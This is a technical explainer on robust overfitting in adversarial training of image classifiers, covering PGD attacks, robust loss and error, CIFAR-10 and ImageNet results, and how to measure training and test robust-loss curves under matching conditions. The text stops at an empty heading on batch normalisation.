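# Train and test robust loss curves as a measure of overfitting in adversarial training

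## Adversarial training, robust loss and robust error

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist deliberate tampering with its inputs. An attack first alters each training example slightly to raise the current model's loss as much as possible, and the model then learns from the altered example. The method has outlasted many rival defences that stronger attacks later broke, but it tends to overfit. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Their model misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images about halfway through training and 51.4% by the end, while its error on attacked training images kept falling.

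Rice and colleagues named this pattern robust overfitting, and later papers report it too. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a smaller network on the same images for 200 epochs and got their most robust model at epoch 108. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes robust overfitting as a central failure mode of the method.

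The model learns from the examples in the training set. The validation set is kept out of training and used to make choices such as when to stop. The test set is also kept out, and is used to measure the final results once those choices are fixed. "Held-out" covers both validation and test examples. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Learning-rate decay is a planned reduction in the size of the weight updates; Rice and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150 of 200.

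### The min-max objective

Take an image $x$ with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its correct label $y$, and a classifier $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits its size:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value, so every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets a pixel value of 120 on the 0-to-255 scale become anything from 112 to 128, a change people rarely notice. Some papers keep that scale and write $\varepsilon = 8$ for the same budget. Other work limits the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and values of $\varepsilon$ are not comparable between the two norms.

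An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$, with $\delta$ within the budget, on which the loss is as high as the attack can make it. By this definition, the model may still classify an adversarial example correctly. Some papers use the term only for inputs that the model misclassifies, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low on such inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its now standard form. For $N$ training examples and a loss function $\ell$ it reads

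$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Because the maximum is inside, the attacker picks each $\delta_i$ after the weights are set and with full knowledge of them, so the defence cannot depend on the attacker not knowing them. Every weight update changes which perturbation is worst, so the attack has to run again on the updated model.

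Mądry and colleagues valued this formulation because it gives a guarantee. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no perturbation within the budget fools the model on that image, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. But the sum runs only over training images, so it can be low while the robust loss on new images is high, as happens in robust overfitting.

The outer step needs the gradient of a maximum over $\delta$, and the best $\delta$ itself depends on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, lets us compute this gradient by finding the maximising $\delta$, holding it fixed, and differentiating the loss with respect to $\theta$ at that point. The theorem requires an exact maximum and a continuously differentiable loss, and standard networks provide neither. Mądry and colleagues instead showed experimentally that the adversarial loss declined steadily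 during training. They plotted only the loss on training examples, so their plot could not have shown a rise on test images. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* adds, as a practical rule, that the method works better the closer the attack comes to the true maximum.

### One step of projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack for the inner problem. It starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeats two operations:

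$$\tilde\delta = \delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x + \delta^{(t)}),\, y\big)\Big)$$

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \max\big(\min(\tilde\delta,\, \varepsilon),\, -\varepsilon\big)$$

The gradient tells the attacker, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size and keeps its direction, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly the step size $\alpha$. The second line is the projection: it clips any pixel that has left the budget back to the nearest edge. Implementations usually also clip $x + \delta$ so that it remains a valid image. (The attack climbs the loss; the word "descent" is there because it descends the negative of the loss.)

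The usual settings are $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $\alpha = 2/255$ and 10 steps (PGD-10). If a pixel's random starting perturbation is +5/255 and the gradient there is positive, the first step takes it to +7/255. Another positive gradient takes it to +9/255, and the projection returns it to +8/255. If the gradient's sign then flips, the next step brings it down to +6/255. Ten steps allow a total movement of 20/255, and a pixel needs only eight to cross from one edge of the budget to the other (16/255). Mądry and colleagues originally trained with seven steps of the same size.

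Rice and colleagues print the gradient as if it were taken at the clean image $x$, which can mislead someone implementing the attack from their formula. Read literally, every step would point the same way, and after eight steps every pixel with a non-zero gradient would sit at the edge of the budget. The fast gradient sign method, a much weaker one-step attack, gives the same result. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) takes the gradient at the current perturbed image in its pseudocode, as does *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) in its formula. Recomputing the gradient there makes several steps more effective than one.

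The random start also guards against the model learning a loss surface that is shallow exactly at the training points and steep a short distance away. According to the tutorial chapter, this can happen when every training attack starts from the clean image, and the attack would then get poor directions at its first step. One random start per image in each epoch is enough during training, since each image gets a new one in the next epoch.

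Training with PGD-10 computes ten gradients with respect to the image before the one that updates the weights. Wong and colleagues estimate that $N$-step adversarial training takes roughly $N$ times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Cross-entropy, robust loss and robust error

A classifier assigns a probability to each class. Cross-entropy, the loss in nearly all of this work, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one:

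$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) = -\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The cross-entropy loss is 0.11 when a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when it gives it 0.01. The loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate an average. With ten classes, a model that gives every class the same probability has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$.

Write $\delta_A(x)$ for the perturbation that some particular attack $A$ finds for image $x$. The robust loss on a set of examples $S$ is the average cross-entropy on the attacked examples, and the robust error is the share of them that the model gets wrong:

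$$\hat L(\theta; S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \ell\big(f_\theta(x + \delta_A(x)),\, y\big)$$

$$\hat E(\theta; S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_\theta(x + \delta_A(x)) \ne y\big]$$

Here $\hat y_\theta$ is the class with the highest probability, and the indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is $1 - \hat E$. Clean error is $\hat E$ computed with $\delta = 0$.

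Robust loss and robust error are only loosely related. In a ten-class problem, an attacked image with a loss above 2.3 is certainly misclassified, because some other class has a higher probability than the correct one. If the loss is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is certainly right. Between those values, the prediction can be right or wrong. The perturbation with the highest loss is therefore not always one that changes the prediction, and some researchers use separate attacks for the two measurements. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) estimates robust loss with PGD and robust error with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks that stops once the model misclassifies the image.

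The hats on $\hat L$ and $\hat E$ mark them as estimates. The quantity in the training objective is the true worst case,

$$L(\theta; S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)$$

and no attack can exceed it, so $\hat L \le L$ always. The same holds for robust error. Ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate that comes out too high about as readily as too low. Robust loss errs in one direction only, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, pointed out. They call the shortfall $L - \hat L$ the model's "obscurity" to the attack, and it can be very large. For one published CIFAR-10 defence with a robust accuracy of 75% in its original evaluation, their stronger attack brought the figure below 10%.

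The gap between the loss PGD finds and the true maximum is probably much smaller for PGD-trained models. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that average loss rises over the early steps of a 20-step attack and then levels off. Neither result rules out a higher maximum that gradient steps rarely reach, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged.

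### The generalisation gap and the best-to-last difference

Two summary numbers come out of the training and held-out curves, and papers sometimes treat them as interchangeable. Let $\hat L_{\text{train}}(t)$ and $\hat L_{\text{held}}(t)$ be the robust losses at checkpoint $t$, and let $T$ be the last checkpoint. The robust generalisation gap compares two sets of examples at one moment:

$$G(t) = \hat L_{\text{held}}(t) - \hat L_{\text{train}}(t)$$

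The best-to-last difference compares two moments on one set of examples:

$$D = \hat L_{\text{held}}(T) - \min_{t \le T} \hat L_{\text{held}}(t)$$

Both have versions in robust error. In the run of Rice and colleagues, $D$ in robust error is 51.4 − 43.2 = 8.2 percentage points. The two numbers come apart easily, as in this invented run:

| Epoch | Training robust loss | Held-out robust loss | Gap $G$ | Rise above the lowest held-out loss so far |
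|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0 |

The gap grows fivefold, yet the model becomes more robust on held-out images at every checkpoint. Stopping at epoch 50 because of the widening gap would have produced a worse model. If training continued to epoch 200 and the loss reached 0.30 on the training images and 1.80 on the held-out images, the gap would be 1.50 and $D$ would be 0.40. Only this last stretch is robust overfitting, and even there, 0.60 of the 1.00 growth in the gap comes from the falling training loss, which does no harm by itself.

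In real runs, too, the gap between training and test robust error can be much larger than the improvement from early stopping. The plain adversarial training of Stutz and colleagues ended with a robust error of 62.8% on test images and 10.7% on training images, a gap of 52.1 points, but the early-stopped checkpoint was only 8.2 points better than the last one. When they also capped the size of the weights, the gap was still 17.5 points, but early stopping brought no improvement. Conversely, under very strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, Rice and colleagues saw the training and test curves coincide, but the final robust error was worse.

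Adversarially trained models normally have some gap between robust accuracy on training and test data. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 models on CIFAR-10 under varied settings and measured gaps from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some models reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images, but none of these exceeded 65% on attacked test images.

The gap $G$ is a difference between two underestimates, so it can be wrong in either direction, whereas measured robust loss can only be too low. The measured gap is too small if the attack falls short by more on held-out images than on training images, and too large in the reverse case. The best-to-last difference subtracts the minimum of the curve, and noise tends to lower that minimum and so inflate the difference. Rice and colleagues therefore average the final value over the last five epochs, but this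 reduces noise only in the final value, not in the minimum. When they added extra unlabelled images to training, the difference was 6.9 points, and they attributed most of it to fluctuation in the test error from epoch to epoch.

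## Why overfitting is judged on held-out adversarial examples

Researchers judge overfitting by robust loss on held-out images because robust training loss and clean test error can both keep improving while the model becomes easier to attack on held-out images. Measuring held-out robust loss takes more computation, since it requires a full attack on every held-out image at every checkpoint. Training already computes the robust loss on training images, and clean test error takes a single pass of each test image through the network.

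### What each curve estimates

The purpose of adversarial training is a low loss on attacked images that the model has never seen. If $P$ is the distribution that produces both the training images and future ones, the quantity to minimise is

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Nobody knows $P$, so researchers estimate $R$ from a sample. If the weights do not depend on the sample, each example's worst-case loss is an independent draw with mean $R(\theta)$, and the sample average is an unbiased estimate of $R(\theta)$, apart from the amount by which the attack falls short of the worst-case loss.

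Training images fail this condition, because the optimiser picks the weights precisely to lower the loss on them. Early on this matters little. The weights have not yet adapted to individual images, and the training and held-out curves run close together. Later the network can lower the training average by memorising images, which does nothing for $R$. Rice and colleagues accordingly note that measurements on the training set cannot detect robust overfitting. (Catastrophic overfitting is different in this respect: a stronger attack reveals it on training images too.)

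More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a version of this for squared loss. Suppose the labels contain random noise of variance $v$, and the model's output changes by at most $K$ per unit of change in the input. On new data the robust loss is at least the clean loss, which is at least $v$, since no model can predict noise. On training data, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ moves each output by at most $K\varepsilon$, so a clean training loss of $C$ keeps the robust training loss at or below $(\sqrt{C} + K\varepsilon)^2$. Subtracting gives

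$$\text{robust generalisation gap} \;\ge\; v - \big(\sqrt{C} + K\varepsilon\big)^2$$

With $v = 0.25$, $C = 0.04$ and $K\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.16. The training loss of a smooth model that fits its training data more closely than the noise allows must therefore underestimate its loss on new data. The result gives no useful bound when labels are nearly noiseless or $K$ is large, and one or both conditions may hold for image classifiers.

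Clean test error is measured on examples that are new to the model, but it leaves out the maximum over $\delta$. An attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so clean error gives a lower bound on true robust error but no upper bound.

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, construct a classifier on which both cheap measurements look excellent and the model is still not robust. They take two classes that lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart and an ordinary classifier $f_{\text{clean}}$ that is accurate on clean inputs but easy to attack, and define

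$$f_S(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ lies within } \varepsilon \text{ of a training input } x_i \\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No attack within the budget can fool $f_S$ on a training input, so the robust training error of $f_S$ is zero. Its clean test error is also low, because new inputs almost always fall outside the memorised regions and $f_{\text{clean}}$ classifies them correctly. But an attacker who perturbs a new input only has to fool $f_{\text{clean}}$, which is as easy as before.

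A network needs roughly $N \times d$ extra parameters to imitate $f_S$, where $N$ is the number of training inputs and $d$ their dimension, while a robust classifier can need a number exponential in $d$ in the worst case. On CIFAR-10, $N \times d$ is about 150 million, more than ten times the size of the ResNet-18 networks that overfit in practice, so real networks probably do not memorise in exactly this way. The construction still proves that no combination of training robust error and clean test error can guarantee a low robust error on new data, so the evaluation images have to be both held out and attacked.

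### Clean and robust error in twelve training runs

The main evidence on how often the curves that take little compute mislead in practice is a set of twelve runs by Rice and colleagues. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Most runs trained with a PGD attack, but on CIFAR-10 they also tried the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an explicit trade-off between clean and robust error. They trained a ResNet-18 in most settings, a much wider network for the main CIFAR-10 run and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

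The table gives test error in per cent. Both "best" columns refer to the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error. "Final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Training | Norm, $\varepsilon$ | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | PGD | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | PGD | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
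| CIFAR-10 | PGD | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 53.7 | 59.8 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 45.0 | 50.6 | 15.9 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 15.7 | 33.9 |
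| CIFAR-100 | PGD | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet | PGD | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | PGD | $\ell_2$, 76/255 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

Robust error rose in all twelve runs, while clean error fell in eight of them. In the main CIFAR-10 run, clean error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% between the best checkpoint and the final model, while robust error rose by 8.2 points. The share of images that the model classifies correctly unless they are attacked grew from about 29% to 38%. Choosing between these two checkpoints by clean error would therefore favor the final model, even though it is less robust.

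Clean error rose in the other four runs, so a clean curve would have given some warning. On CIFAR-100 with $\ell_2$ attacks, clean error rose by 2.4 points while robust error rose by 5.7. With TRADES under $\ell_2$, clean error more than doubled, but this run is weak evidence about TRADES. The published code had no default settings for $\ell_2$ training on CIFAR-10, so Rice and colleagues used the attack settings from their PGD runs. Even the best checkpoint had a robust error of 53.6%, compared with 28.4% for plain PGD training at the same budget, which suggests these settings were poorly suited to TRADES.

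The two ImageNet runs show the largest rises and deserve the most caution. Rice and colleagues started from released checkpoints that were already robust and continued training at a low learning rate. They had logs for only one of the two models, so they did not know how long the other had already trained. The curves were so noisy that they plotted ten-epoch averages. For the $\ell_\infty$ model, robust error rose by 22.8 points, and its final value had a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs. Clean error rose by 13.5 points, but its final value had a standard deviation of 14.3 points over the same epochs, so the increase in robust error is much clearer. For the $\ell_2$ model, the paper gives three different budgets in different places (76/255, 128/255 and 3), so its row should not be compared with other $\ell_2$ results.

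*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) also reports robust overfitting on ImageNet, but that experiment also started from a released model and trained it for 50 more epochs. Neither experiment shows how large the effect is when ImageNet training starts from random weights.

### The contrast with ordinary training

In ordinary training, test error usually keeps improving, or at least does not get worse, after the network has fitted its training set. (Cross-entropy on test images can rise even while error falls.) Many practitioners therefore train for as long as they can. They also commonly save the best checkpoint, but as Rice and colleagues point out, it tends to be one near the end of training, so using it instead of the final one makes little difference. In adversarial training, training for this long makes the network perform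 worse on held-out adversarial examples.

Large networks also overfit in adversarial training, even though they show "double descent", which researchers often cite to explain why ordinary deep networks overfit so little. In double descent, test error first falls as a network grows, then rises around the size at which the network can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Rice and colleagues found this pattern under attack when they varied the width of their network, but it did not remove robust overfitting. Doubling the width of the main CIFAR-10 network lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final one from 51.4% to 48.8%, so the larger network's error still rose 7.0 points from its best to its final value. Training for more epochs therefore hurt even the wider network, although extra epochs and extra parameters both make it easier to fit the training set.

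Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial perturbations, keeping their other settings the same. The features it relied on barely changed between epochs 150 and 200, whereas those of adversarially trained networks changed markedly after the best checkpoint. This fits the contrast between standard and adversarial training, though it measures the networks' features rather than their test error.

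### How the effect depends on the budget

Ordinary training is adversarial training with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0$, so we would expect robust overfitting to appear gradually as the budget grows. Wei and colleagues plotted training and test robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. At 2/255, test robust accuracy falls slightly late in training, and the fall becomes more severe as the budget rises to 8/255. Xiao and colleagues found the same ordering for budgets from 2/255 to 10/255 with a fixed learning rate of 0.01, so the dependence on $\varepsilon$ does not require a drop in the learning rate. The absence of robust overfitting at 2/255 is therefore only weak evidence that a method prevents it.

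Wei and colleagues also report robust test accuracy at larger budgets, where the trend appears to reverse:

| Training budget | Epoch 10 | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Drop, in points | Drop, as share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

They conclude that robust overfitting declines at perturbation budgets above 8/255, and attribute this to the features the network learns early in training. But the drop in robust accuracy is close to a tenth of the best accuracy in every row. A model with lower robust accuracy has less to lose, which may explain most of the decline in overfitting as measured in percentage points. Each model was also probably tested against attacks at its own budget, so the three rows would measure resistance to three different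 attacks.

The runs by Rice and colleagues allow a rougher comparison between norms. On SVHN, robust error rose by 6.6 points under $\ell_\infty$ and 1.2 under $\ell_2$. On CIFAR-100, it rose by 6.7 and 5.7 points. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on these images allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.7, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget of 128/255. The smaller rises under $\ell_2$ could therefore reflect a weaker attacker. They could also reflect the shape of the allowed set, since an $\ell_2$ attacker can put its whole budget into a few pixels.

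### Why robustness takes more data

Theory offers two kinds of explanation for a large gap between training and held-out robust loss, one of which concerns the number of training examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) starts from a CIFAR-10 network that had completely fitted its training set under attack. The network classified about 87% of clean test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, about 50 points below its training accuracy under attack. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the same approach reached around 90% robust accuracy with a small gap.

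They then studied a case simple enough for exact analysis. There are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and inputs have the form

$$x = y\mu + \sigma g$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, $g$ is standard Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions, and $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. In high dimensions the noise in any single coordinate is much larger than the signal, but the $d$ coordinates together separate the classes well. One training example is enough for an accurate classifier. Take $w = yx$ from that example and classify new inputs by the sign of $w \cdot x$. With high probability, the clean error is at most 1%.

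An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift every coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score $y\,(w \cdot x)$ by $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The score itself averages about $d$. With one training example, $w$ is mostly noise, its coordinates have size around $d^{1/4}$, and $\|w\|_1$ is around $d^{5/4}$. The attacker wins once $\varepsilon$ exceeds roughly $d^{-1/4}$, which is tiny in high dimensions. Averaging $yx$ over $n$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, and the classifier becomes robust again when

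$$n \;\gtrsim\; \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other learning algorithm does much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error of any algorithm is close to one half, no better than ignoring the input. So in this model, a training set that is large enough for clean accuracy can be far too small for robust accuracy, which is how a clean test curve can look good while the robust one does not.

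However, how much extra data robustness requires depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values, it undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example suffices again. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a rounding layer reduced the number of examples a robust MNIST network needed. On CIFAR-10, the rounding layer made no significant difference.

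A shortage of data can explain why the gap $G$ is large at the end of training, but not why held-out robust loss falls for a hundred epochs and then rises.

### Stability bounds and training time

Stability theory takes training time into account. A training algorithm is $\beta$-uniformly stable if replacing any one of its $N$ training examples changes the expected loss on any test example by at most $\beta$. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved in 2016 that the expected generalisation gap of such an algorithm is also at most $\beta$.

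We can find $\beta$ by comparing two copies of a model trained from the same starting weights and in the same random order, on two training sets that differ in one example. We assume the loss is convex in the weights, changes by at most $K$ per unit change in them, and has a gradient that varies smoothly. In ordinary training with a small learning rate $\eta$, an update on a shared example never increases the distance between the two copies' weights. Only an update on the differing example can increase it, by at most $2K\eta$, and that example comes up once in $N$ updates on average.

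In adversarial training, updates on shared examples can separate the copies too. Two models with almost identical weights may have quite different worst-case perturbations for the same image, and so receive different gradients. Xiao and colleagues show that the extra difference in the gradients is at most $2K_x\varepsilon$, where $K_x$ measures how fast the gradient changes with the input. Adding up $m$ updates gives

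$$\text{expected gap} \;\le\; K\Big(2K_x\varepsilon + \frac{2K}{N}\Big)\,\eta\, m$$

The bound grows with training time and with the budget. At $\varepsilon = 0$ it reduces to the result for ordinary training, which a large training set makes small. Xiao and colleagues then add a standard bound on how far the training loss still is from its minimum, which shrinks as $m$ grows. The sum first falls and then rises, with its lowest point at

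$$m^* = \frac{r_0}{\eta\sqrt{2KK_x\varepsilon + 2K^2/N}}$$

where $r_0$ is the distance from the starting weights to the optimal ones. This has the shape of a held-out robust loss curve, and it puts the turning point earlier for larger budgets.

The resemblance is suggestive, but a rising upper bound does not prove that the gap rises. Xiao and colleagues have a lower bound that grows with $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$, but it applies to the distance between the two copies' weights and only for specially chosen losses. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) points out that the term in $\varepsilon$ remains even with unlimited training data, and offers this as a possible reason for robust overfitting. But the bound must be far too loose in that limit. If each update uses one image, $m$ updates use at most $m$ of the $N$ training images. The unused images are equivalent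 to held-out data, so for a fixed $m$ and a bounded loss the real gap shrinks to zero as $N$ grows.

Uniform stability also does not depend on the data distribution, because, as *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) notes, its definition compares arbitrary pairs of training sets. If the constants were equal, the bound would be the same for MNIST and CIFAR-10, although their generalization gaps are very different.

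Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extend the convex bound to several computers that each train on their own data and exchange weights with their neighbours. They tested it with logistic regression, where the convexity assumption holds, on artificial data with 200 input features, using ten computers with ten examples each. For this model a formula gives the worst perturbation exactly, so the measured gap does not depend on the strength of an attack. The gap grew with both $\varepsilon$ and the number of updates on every pattern of connections they tried, which shows that it can grow without a deep network. However, the held-out loss could have fallen while the gap grew, and they did not report it separately.

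Deep networks violate most of the bound's assumptions. Their loss is not convex in the weights. Xiao and colleagues have a version for non-convex losses, but it requires the loss to have an upper limit, which cross-entropy lacks. It also requires the learning rate to shrink in proportion to $1/t$ at update $t$, whereas the usual schedule keeps it constant for the first hundred epochs. The common ReLU activation function has a kink at zero, which breaks the smoothness condition, although Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that very large networks come close to satisfying it. Finally, $K_x$ is a worst case over all weights and inputs, and it may be so large that the bound exceeds any loss a network would reach.

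The formula for $m^*$ cannot replace measurement, because it contains the distance to the optimal weights, which nobody knows in advance. Xiao and colleagues suggest using a validation set to decide when to stop.

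## Measuring the training and test curves under matching conditions

The robust generalisation gap should reflect only the difference between images the model has trained on and images it has not. Researchers often take a shortcut that introduces other differences: they plot the training loss logged during each epoch next to a test loss computed after the epoch ends. The two losses then come from different weights, different versions of the images and different network settings.

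### The procedure

To measure both curves under the same conditions:

1. Before training, set aside a validation set from the training data, and leave the test set alone until the end.
2. Draw a random subset of the training images and an equally large subset of the held-out images, and keep the same two subsets for the whole run.
3. After an epoch, save a checkpoint. Load it with its weights frozen, the network in evaluation mode and data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and the like) switched off.
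4. Run the same attack on both subsets, with the same budget, step size, number of steps and number of random restarts.
5. Record the cross-entropy and the prediction for every attacked image and every clean one, then average them into robust loss, robust error, clean loss and clean error.

A small share of the training images can be enough for a validation set. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the validation curve of their ResNet-18 closely followed its test curve. The checkpoint they chose using the validation set had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

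In step 4, the attack has to run from scratch at every checkpoint, for its full number of steps on every image. The *robust overfitting* code repository (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) includes an option for re-evaluating a saved model that stops attacking each image as soon as the model misclassifies it. This does not distort the robust error, but the loss on those images would usually have kept rising, so the re-evaluated robust loss is lower than the loss logged during training for the same weights.

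### What a training log records

The *robust overfitting* code logs losses in a typical way. In each epoch, the script goes through the training images in about 390 batches of 128. It attacks each batch, computes the loss, adds it to a running total and updates the weights, so the training robust loss it prints is an average over about 390 slightly different models. After the epoch, it freezes the weights, switches to evaluation mode and runs the same PGD-10 attack on the unaltered test images.

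Each mismatch pushes the logged gap in a particular direction:

| Mismatch | Logged training loss | Logged gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weights improve during the epoch | too high | too small |
| Training images are cropped, flipped or otherwise altered | usually too high | usually too small |
| Dropout (random switching-off of units) is active in training | usually too high | usually too small |
| The log includes a weight penalty or uses blended labels | too high | too small |
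| Batch normalisation runs in training mode | probably too low | probably too large |
| The training attack is weaker than the test attack | too low | too large |

One of the released logs covers a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs, numbered from 0. The learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 60.

| Epoch | Logged training robust loss | Test robust loss | Logged gap |
|---|---|---|---|
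| 0 | 2.158 | 1.973 | −0.185 |
| 59 | 1.412 | 1.407 | −0.005 |
| 60 | 1.233 | 1.268 | 0.035 |
| 64 | 1.112 | 1.249 | 0.138 |
| 109 | 0.868 | 1.505 | 0.637 |

After the first epoch, the model appears to do better on test images than on the images it trained on. Part of this difference arises because the logged training loss is an average over the epoch, during which the weights change. That average roughly describes the model halfway through the epoch, so the midpoint between two consecutive log entries estimates the training loss at the end of the earlier epoch. The entry for epoch 1 is 1.973, which puts the training loss at the end of epoch 0 near 2.07 and halves the negative gap to about −0.09.

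The same correction matters at epoch 60. The next log entry is 1.170, so the training loss at the end of epoch 60 was about 1.20 and the gap was about 0.07, nearly twice the logged gap. By the end of the run, the logged loss falls by only about 0.004 per epoch, so the correction is negligible next to a gap of 0.64. The log is therefore most misleading in the first few epochs and just after a drop in the learning rate, where the best checkpoint often lies, but it is a reasonable guide to whether there is a large gap at the end.

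Augmentation is harder to correct for. The CIFAR-10 script pads each training image by four pixels on every side, cuts out a random 32-by-32 square and flips half of the results. This gives 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible versions of each image, including the original, so the model sees the original about once on average in 200 epochs. Shifted versions lose part of the picture and are probably harder to classify, so the logged loss should be higher than the loss on the originals, but the size of the difference can't be determined from the log.

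The size of this error also differs between datasets, because the CIFAR-100 script adds rotations of up to 15 degrees and the SVHN script uses no augmentation. If the logged gap is larger on SVHN than on CIFAR-100, some of the difference may come from this difference in augmentation.

The problem is worse for runs that test a remedy for overfitting. With mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, the script logs the loss on the blended labels and counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the first image's label. A model could make sensible predictions on every blended image and still have a low logged training accuracy. With an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights, the script adds the penalty to the robust loss before logging it. In both cases, the logged gap between training and test performance shrinks even if the model memorises just as much.

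The script computes the logged robust training loss before each weight update, but it computes the clean training loss after the update, on the batch the model has just trained on. This biases the logged clean loss slightly low relative to the robust loss.

### Batch normalisation

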